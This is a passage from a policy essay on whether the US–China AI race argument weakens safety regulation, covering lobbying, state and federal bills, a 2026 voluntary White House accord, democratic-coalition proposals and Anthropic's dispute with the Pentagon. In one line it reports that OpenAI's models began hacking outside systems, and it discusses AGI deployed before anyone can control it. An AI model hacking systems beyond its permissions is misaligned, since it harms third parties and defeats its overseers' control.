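Abiri also disputes that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The American drug regulator's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. He adds that California's rules on zero-emission cars helped create Tesla.

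Most of these examples compare good regulation with bad regulation. The drug regulator became faster because Congress gave it deadlines and let it charge companies fees, but having no review would have been faster. One survey Abiri cites to show that investors want clear rules was about digital assets, not AI. He also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. His evidence refutes the claim that any rule means losing the race, but a legislator couldn't use it to estimate what a particular AI law would cost.

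### Would deregulation make a country safer?

The last assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment removes. Abiri tests it over three periods taken from Dario Amodei's July 2023 testimony to the Senate.

In the near term, roughly a year, Abiri worries most about disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. He lists three common proposals for dealing with fakes: tamper-evident labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show people, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Each needs a law or a treaty to work. The big AI companies voluntarily promised labelling in 2023, but Abiri finds its large-scale use has been "sporadic to nonexistent".

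The medium-term danger, one to three years away, is biological weapons. Amodei warned in 2023 that within two or three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a sophisticated biological attack. That period ended in mid-2026, so on his timetable this danger should no longer count as a future one. Abiri wants DNA suppliers to screen their orders and developers to evaluate models before release.

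In the long term, Abiri expects competition to drive companies and governments to deploy AGI before anyone can control it. He describes a race "to be the first to push a button we cannot un-push". Each country's haste gives the other a reason to hurry, and both end up more vulnerable.

Abiri's case is strongest for rules that don't apply to AI developers. Screening synthetic DNA orders takes sellers some time, but it doesn't delay frontier models, and neither do disclosure rules for social media platforms. China's progress is therefore no reason to oppose either measure. These rules also work whatever model an attacker uses, whereas American rules on developers can't stop someone from downloading a Chinese open-weight model.

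AGI creates a real trade-off between testing and staying ahead, because the company that would have to stop and test its model is also the one trying to keep its lead. Abiri says deregulation "guarantees" that countries will deploy systems they can't control, which is much too strong. Whether giving up some testing is worth the risk depends on how likely that outcome is and how bad an authoritarian lead would be.

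### What happens to costs and benefits in a race

Arbel and Tokson, law professors at the universities of Alabama and Utah, think an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as something the country must have whatever the consequences. When governments regulate medicines, cars, coal-fired power stations and toxic chemicals, they weigh a rule's benefits against its costs, including the cost to firms with foreign competitors. People who believe they are in a race that only one country can win tend to skip this step, because almost any delay seems too damaging.

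They also argue that the leader helps the follower by moving faster. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked. But the release showed other laboratories that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Such leads depend on factories, huge investment and skills that people can't easily write down. An advocate could reply that America's lead in compute is the same kind of lead. That is a good reply, but it weakens the case against regulating models, because a law requiring companies to test their models wouldn't take away their chips.

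Arbel and Tokson expect that laboratories would balance safety and speed more carefully without the race. This seems optimistic, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another. They are more convincing when they say the race may give a laboratory that neglects safety "a convenient alibi".

### China has binding rules too

Chinese companies do have to follow such rules, at least for products they offer to the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, followed by rules that require labels on deepfakes. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed registration. Congress had passed no comparable law, so a company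 launching a chatbot faced more regulation in some ways in Beijing than in San Francisco.

The rules did cause delays at first. Baidu waited about six months for the security assessment of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. Abiri says that most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork.

China has also softened rules to help its companies. An early draft of the 2023 measures would have required a licence for every service and made companies guarantee that their models' output was true. Regulators dropped both demands. Abiri considers this a narrower, Chinese version of the regulation sacrifice, in which the government protects speed but keeps its controls on content. He infers the motive from public statements and successive drafts, because Beijing doesn't hold open hearings where companies argue their case.

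An advocate of the democratic lead could fairly object that much of this regulation is censorship. A company can satisfy an official that its chatbot won't discuss Tiananmen Square without learning whether it would help someone make a pathogen. So China's rules are poor evidence that its models are safe. They are better evidence that a country can require checks before public release and stay within months of the frontier. The rules may still have slowed China down, since nobody knows how good its models would be without them.

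### The argument before ChatGPT

American technology companies were citing competition with China as a reason not to regulate them years before most people had heard of generative AI. *US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces this argument through debates on antitrust, privacy and subsidies.

When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, a journalist photographed his notes. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he was to say that this "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security dangers of antitrust bills in the House. Twelve former senior defence officials then made much the same case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology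 companies.

The race argument also appeared in the privacy debate. Zuckerberg warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could make America fall behind China. Later, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race in arguing against a proposed federal privacy law, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Yet China was tightening its own data protection rules at the time and enforcing antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent.

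Congress passed neither the antitrust bills nor the privacy act, but that doesn't show that the China argument defeated them. The privacy bill also faced opposition from California Democrats, who didn't want it to override their state's stronger law, and from Maria Cantwell, chair of the Senate committee responsible, who thought its enforcement was too weak. The Biden administration rejected the antitrust version of the China argument in its July 2021 competition order, which stated that the answer to foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". AI Now shows who used the argument and what they wanted, but not whether it changed any votes.

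The AI Now Institute's later report, *AI Arms Race 2.0*, finds that companies once cited the race to block rules but now cite it to seek government support, including investment and subsidies. Officials also cite the rivalry with China to justify export controls, which Oracle and Nvidia have opposed. So the race argument doesn't always reduce regulation, and it has led to some of the strictest rules that any part of the AI industry faces.

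### Fights over state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that in 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for something risky. The campaign may have made the veto easier, but the China argument didn't stop California from regulating AI. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

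When the White House asked for advice on its *AI Action Plan* in March 2025, OpenAI complained that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine American leadership, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also wrote about strengthening American dominance, according to Abiri, but it asked that federal agencies be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

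The plan gave the companies part of what they wanted. It discouraged states from regulating AI by advising agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, but it didn't include the change to copyright law that OpenAI had asked for. The administration already favoured deregulation, so it would probably have opposed state rules even without the companies' letters.

The clearest test of the argument came that summer. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements said "we can't let China get the upper hand". But the House vote is weak evidence that the argument persuaded anyone. The ban was a few paragraphs in an enormous bill that passed by a single vote, and at least one Republican who voted for it said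 afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there.

In the Senate, supporters had to defend the ban on its own. Attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, as did Republican governors, who didn't want to lose power over their own states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It was at least one exception to what Samm Sacks, the China specialist, later described to Transformer as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

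Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill later in the year, and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 in which he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and argued that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials found too burdensome. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and New York's governor signed a new law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, little more than a week later.

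The industry also prepared for the elections. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political action committee that raised over $100 million. Its aims included opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

### Europe's delay

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the AI Act's main duties, which had been due to begin in August 2026. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, would take effect by December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices by August 2028.

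The delay has simpler explanations than the AI race. The technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready, large European companies had asked for a pause, and the Commission was cutting paperwork in many industries because it worried about slow growth. Its plans owed a good deal to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which compares Europe mainly with America and China. Some people in Europe do talk about an AI race, though, and Vance had warned European leaders in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

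If Europe delays its rules to catch up with America, it is competing with another democracy rather than preventing an authoritarian lead. The delay is therefore an example of competition weakening regulation, but only weak evidence that the democratic lead argument does so. Delaying the rules may not help Europe catch up, either. Anu Bradford, a law professor whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's technology gap much more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets than to digital regulation.

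### Self-regulation in 2026

By September 2026, a series of AI safety failures had given Congress more reason to act. On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The next day, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

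Senators from both parties were also negotiating a safety bill, but they disagreed over how far it should go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked a safety bill from Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided even within their own parties. Those divisions can explain the failure without China, though concern about competition with China may have influenced some senators.

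Trump offered a voluntary pact instead. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies joined him at the White House for the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". They include checks by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also lists internal controls.

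Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means a company can ignore it without breaking the law. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it doesn't rule out a stricter system.

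Outside evaluators and independent boards could help if the companies gave them real power. But Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company's promise to police itself can't be relied on to prevent this kind of failure.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording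 on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. So the company that makes the fullest case for an American lead does want a federal law, but its first draft would have required less of AI companies than many safety advocates wanted.

Trump briefly softened his position in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

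By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI doesn't seem to have decided many races, according to Transformer's November analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favoured safety rules did well. A strong AI law became much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

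### Cause or decoration?

| Case | Who cited China or the race | What happened | Probable role of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust and privacy bills, 2021–22 | Technology lobbyists, former defence officials | Congress passed none of them | One objection among several |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | A campaign that Andreessen Horowitz paid for | A veto, then a milder law | Small |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Cruz, trade groups, advertisers | The House passed it and the Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | It helped promote the ban but couldn't save it |
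| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Trump | The order took effect, but states kept legislating | The main public justification |
| Delay of the EU's AI Act, proposed in 2025 | European companies, Vance | The Commission proposed later deadlines | Minor beside general competitiveness |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Trump, in the same month | A voluntary pact and no federal law | It supported a preference he already had |

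The race argument works best when its users only need to block something, or when a president can act without Congress. It did worst when senators had to vote directly on a ban and answer to parents, musicians and their own governors. Most bills in Congress fail anyway, so critics who count failed bills as victories for the race argument overstate its influence.

Another test is whether the people who cite China against safety rules also worry about China when rules aren't the issue. The Trump administration fought state AI laws in the name of beating China, but it also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there. China would gain far more from those chips than from OpenAI spending a month on testing. The sales do fit Sacks's idea of winning, which is that the world runs on American technology, but by that definition a safety test in California hardly matters to the race either.

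This administration seems to use competition with China mostly to justify a policy it wanted anyway. The race argument may have mattered more to people who had no strong view on regulation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, wanted AI legislation in 2023 but warned that it mustn't stifle innovation, because the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead". A legislator with those concerns might well accept a weaker bill out of fear of China, and nobody outside the negotiations would be able to tell that this was the reason.

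### What advocates of a lead can reply

Some rules do slow AI development. ERNIE Bot's six-month wait was nearly as long as the American lead, so a similar delay in Washington would be serious. Companies are also right that complying with fifty different state laws could cost far more than complying with a single federal one. That is a good reason to pass a federal law, but the ten-year ban would have blocked state laws without putting a federal one in their place.

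Many advocates of a democratic lead in AI also want regulation. Warner and Hickenlooper both do, and Amodei has set out principles for legislation. Their argument doesn't require them to choose between the two, because it is about who should be ahead, and a safety rule needn't change that. The critics' best response is that people who want no rules can use a speech about the danger of falling behind, whatever the speaker intended. This is a fair warning about how to present the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

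The race argument has also won support for safety measures. Biden's 2023 order used a defence production law to require developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. In their 2025 submissions, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered to work with federal agencies on the security risks of frontier models. CAISI tested Chinese models partly because of the rivalry, and its results gave the public some of the best evidence available on how those models behave. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export powers it had developed largely for use against China, a more drastic step than any taken against a frontier model under an American safety law.

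Support for regulation that rests on the race argument tends to cover only threats to national security. Officials who think of AI as a contest with China have much more reason to test whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon than to study what a chatbot does to a lonely teenager. Yet concerns unrelated to security, such as Blackburn's worries about children and musicians, helped defeat the ban on state AI laws.

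## Democratic AI governance as an offer to other countries

Some advocates of a democratic lead think trusted rules can help a democracy win the AI race by attracting foreign buyers. They expect foreign governments to feel safer buying a model if independent testers check it and courts can punish its maker. A government that has built its hospitals and tax office around American AI may then also want American rules and allies.

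Technical standards are the clearest example. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can strengthen its lead in technology and keep its companies ahead in foreign markets. Suppose Kenya required every chatbot to pass a test that American companies already run. An American company could start selling there almost at once, while a Chinese one would have extra work to do. If Kenya copied a Chinese test instead, Chinese companies would have the advantage. Large markets have the most influence over standards. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two, which Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect."

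A democracy's conduct at home can open or close markets abroad, so distrust costs money too. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that more than 5,000 companies used to move Europeans' personal data to the United States, because it found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

### Amodei's entente

The most ambitious plan of this kind comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 that is mostly about curing diseases and ending poverty. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace by itself, since it also helps propagandists and secret police. Democracies therefore have to bring that result about, and his entente strategy has four steps:

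1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". It secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. The coalition uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, which is the carrot. In exchange, they support its strategy to promote democracy.
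4. As countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they would do better to stop competing and take the same bargain.

If all this worked, Amodei thinks it could lead to an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival. He also hopes the coalition could provide AI services that dictators can't block. He imagines every dissident carrying in their pocket a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He calls the strategy his "current guess" and says it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to use the carrot and when to use the stick. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that others privately call the same idea "hegemony" or "crush China".

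Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. America supplied a research reactor to the Shah's autocratic government in Iran, and heavy water for an Indian reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. The programme won America friends but didn't make them democratic, and America couldn't take the knowledge back when a government changed its plans.

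The coalition can withdraw AI more easily if it runs the systems in its own data centres and sells only access. But a government that knows this will be more reluctant to depend on the AI.

The isolation step has had little support from the politicians who would have to carry it out. In November 2026, Liu and Widder wrote that Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, where people expected them to continue their talks on AI. Isolation also fails if the isolated country has something good of its own to offer, as China does.

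### Altman's coalition

Sam Altman had made a similar case three months before Amodei in *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in The Washington Post. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power, and that "there is no third option". In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that Washington wasn't taking the matter seriously enough.

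He wanted America to do four things. Companies should protect their models and training data from theft. The country should build many more data centres and power plants, and train more engineers. The government should develop a policy of commercial diplomacy for AI, including which chips and data could go into data centres abroad. And countries should find new ways to agree on norms, with a role for poorer countries and a continuing dialogue with China. To help set these norms, he suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or one like ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses.

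Altman's plan doesn't rely on military pressure, and he wanted to include China in discussions from the start. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* finds that he and Amodei still differ, with Amodei pushing for tighter chip controls. Altman also offered a more specific incentive, an investment fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". The fund would directly pay governments for following democratic rules, though he didn't explain what the protocols would contain.

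Altman predicted that authoritarian governments would "keep a close hold" on AI's benefits, but Chinese companies have released some of the best freely downloadable models. He had also urged the coalition to make open models readily available to developers in other countries. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, but Chinese companies had by then been releasing theirs for years.

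### What governments built

No government adopted either plan in full. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came closest to turning a coalition into law. It gave 18 allies and partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips and limited how many most other countries could buy, including India, Poland and Israel, which all hold competitive elections. The administration sorted countries by how far it trusted them to keep chips away from China. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

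Other arrangements lasted longer. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, as part of what it called the Hiroshima process. Companies that follow the code test their models before release, publish the models' limits, protect the models from theft and work on ways to label AI-generated content. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they do this, but companies face no penalty for a poor account. Under the G7's principles, companies should also avoid building AI that undermines democratic values. More than 50 countries and regions have joined a "friends group" that supports the process, including the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers inherit their power.

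The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, went further in September 2024, when it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments that ratify it must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. For private companies, governments can apply the treaty's duties or address the risks in some other way.

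The treaty excludes national defence. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although they must still respect international law. So it is weakest on military and intelligence uses, where a misbehaving government could do the most damage. The Biden administration signed the treaty, but signing it doesn't by itself change American law.

Trump's programme is commercial. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to help export complete packages of American AI, including chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The sellers must comply with export controls, so a buyer has to satisfy the US government about where the chips will go and who will use them, but it doesn't have to hold elections or limit surveillance. The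 *AI Action Plan* offers American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". In November 2025, outside this programme, the Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each.

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members sign a non-binding declaration agreeing to reduce risky dependence on single suppliers and protect sensitive technology. The first to sign included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India joined in February.

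| Arrangement | What members must do | Does it require democratic conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Companies follow a voluntary code; friendly governments only declare support | It asks companies to respect democratic values, but doesn't test governments |
| Council of Europe convention | Pass or keep laws that make public use of AI respect rights, with remedies for people it harms | Yes, with exceptions for defence and national security |
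| US AI exports programme | Buy American packages and respect export controls | No |
| Pax Silica | Cooperate on supply chains and protect sensitive technology | No |

So the arrangements that require democratic conduct offer very little in return, while those backed by chips and money don't require it. An advocate can point out that NATO protected democracies even though Portugal, one of its founders in 1949, was a dictatorship. A coalition against China could protect its members' security in the same way, but it would lack Amodei's third step, in which countries support democracy in exchange for AI.

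### The Paris refusal

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement in favour of inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech at the summit that working with authoritarian regimes on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

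The British complaint was fair, because the statement was vague and not binding. But for the same reason, signing it would have had little downside. China and most of America's allies signed a text about AI governance, while the United States, which was supposed to lead the democratic coalition, did not.

America has been just as wary of the United Nations. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

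### China's offer

China presents itself as willing to work with every country. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. This was probably a complaint about chip controls, but it also applies to the entente strategy that Amodei proposed a year later.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States, and China had sponsored an American resolution on safe AI a few months earlier. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there. China has attached no democratic conditions to these efforts, and some governments will find that attractive in itself.

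In *Yin and Yang of AI Imperialism*, a column in an Indian newspaper, Sridevan (2025) contrasted Li's call for consensus with the American government's talk of dominance that same summer. But Sridevan thinks both countries want to dominate, and that China hopes to do it by leading a consensus.

Wong and Fedasiuk worry that this diplomacy is working. They describe China gaining ground in developing countries by promising "inclusiveness" and an AI policy centred on development, while Washington stays suspicious of international forums. They object to the content of Chinese rules as well as to who writes them, because Chinese regulators treat model safety primarily as a matter of protecting the regime. A government think tank's safety benchmark, for example, has a category for "sensitive politics" that covers territorial sovereignty and historical issues. If other countries adopted tests like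 that, an American company might have to choose between losing a market and training its model to avoid offending Beijing over Taiwan.

Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's participation may be mostly for show, but argue that it builds China's reputation either way. They want Washington to join the negotiations and shape the result. This is good advice even for someone who expects little from the UN, since other countries can reach an agreement without the United States.

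They also fear that cheap open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards, but that link is weaker, because a country can use the models for years and still base its AI law on the EU's. A developer in Nairobi who downloads Alibaba's Qwen can retrain it, run it on American chips and ignore Chinese regulators. Chinese models have already spread inside American companies without bringing Chinese law with them. The models do shape users' habits and bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and China also exports a great deal of surveillance technology.

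### Countries with little say in either camp

Much of the world has no frontier AI laboratory. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the billions of people outside the two leading countries deserve a say in what AI is for, whose needs it serves and how governments control it. Their schools and hospitals are adopting AI, but people in other countries mostly decide how safe it has to be, whose values it reflects and which languages it handles well.

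Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports the essay's figures. From 2022 to June 2026, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity went to the United States, 10% to China and 18% to all other countries. The United States and China accounted for about 70% of data centres' electricity use in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment looked at over 10,000 authors of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that three-quarters worked for American or Chinese employers.

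The computing figures don't look very bipolar, though. America got seven times as much new capacity as China, and the other countries together got nearly twice as much as China. A group of those countries could in principle bargain with both powers, but they are scattered, and American companies own some of the data centres on their soil.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called AI "primarily a two-horse race" at a New York event held by Rest of World (2026). An essay in Fortune (2026) is more hopeful about medium-sized powers, and suggests they could gain leverage through unusual partnerships that combine Saudi energy, specialised applications from France and Israel, and Indian engineers. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* says such countries should build international safety rules, but notes that they will have to work closely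 with the Silicon Valley companies that dominate their own technology.

A government's choice between the two offers can be written as a simple inequality. Let *B* be what it gains from the democratic coalition's AI, *C* what the coalition's conditions cost it, and *R* what it could get from China or anyone else. It joins if

*B* − *C* > *R*

A lead in frontier models makes the democracies' offer more attractive, while free Chinese models make it easier to turn down. The conditions ask little of a democracy, which would hold elections anyway, but a ruler who would lose power by accepting them has a strong reason to refuse. Strict conditions therefore mostly attract countries that don't need persuading. The quickest way to bring in the others is to drop the conditions, as Washington has largely done.

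The inequality also assumes that a government has to choose a side, and few want to. Most would rather buy Nvidia chips, download China's Qwen models and send delegates to every meeting. The entente strategy can isolate China only if members give up some of these options, which makes joining less attractive. According to ICTworks, a site for people who use technology in development projects, Chinese AI is cheaper and easier to get but raises concerns about governance, while Western AI may exclude the communities a project is meant to help.

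Reliability matters as well as price. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers lost access until the government relented. A foreign hospital that relied on one of them would have had no say and no warning. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the hospital has already downloaded. An essay from George Mason University describes American policymakers as "obsessed with weaponizing their country's AI advantages", and the June restrictions lend some support to that description.

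Some countries may not need a leader. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge argues that institutions facing similar problems are independently arriving at similar priorities, in forums the West doesn't control. It expects such agreement to last longer than a grand bargain, because nobody can dismiss it as a Western imposition. If that is right, democracies could get many of the rules they want without first winning the lead in AI, provided they take part while other countries are still writing those rules.

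### Limits on democracies' own use of AI

An offer of democratic AI is hard to believe if the countries making it use AI against their own citizens. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" that no democracy should cross.

Amodei doesn't think existing law is enough to prevent mass surveillance with AI. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but he thinks the government could probably record every conversation people have in public without violating it. In the past, such recordings would have been nearly useless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them, connect them and estimate how loyal each citizen is. He would support new civil liberties laws or perhaps a constitutional amendment to prevent this.

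He finds fully autonomous weapons a harder case, because democracies may need them for defence. He worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such systems directly.

Amodei then wants democracies to use their own restraint as a precedent for an international taboo, and would treat some large-scale surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. In his plan, democracies limit themselves before they ask others to respect the same limits, so a democracy that never does this has no precedent to offer.

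Nathan J. Robinson, writing in Current Affairs, finds the position contradictory because Amodei explains the terrible power of these systems and then works to hand it to "the world's most lethal military machine". Amodei would answer that dictatorships will have such tools anyway and that limits can restrain democratic armies. Within weeks of his essay, the American government was fighting his company over those limits.

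### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department began using Claude in 2024. In January 2026 it asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that buying AI from Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, according to a court's account quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon could then remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

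The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

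That is a good argument against letting companies write military policy, but a much weaker one for the designation, because the Pentagon could have bought a different model, as governments do when they dislike a supplier's terms. And if Amodei is right that the law would allow mass recording of public conversations, requiring use to be "lawful" would not prevent it.

Two courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of two designations. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliating against critics, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She also noted that the Pentagon kept trying to work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which casts doubt on whether officials feared sabotage.

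On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law on supply-chain risks didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

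On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

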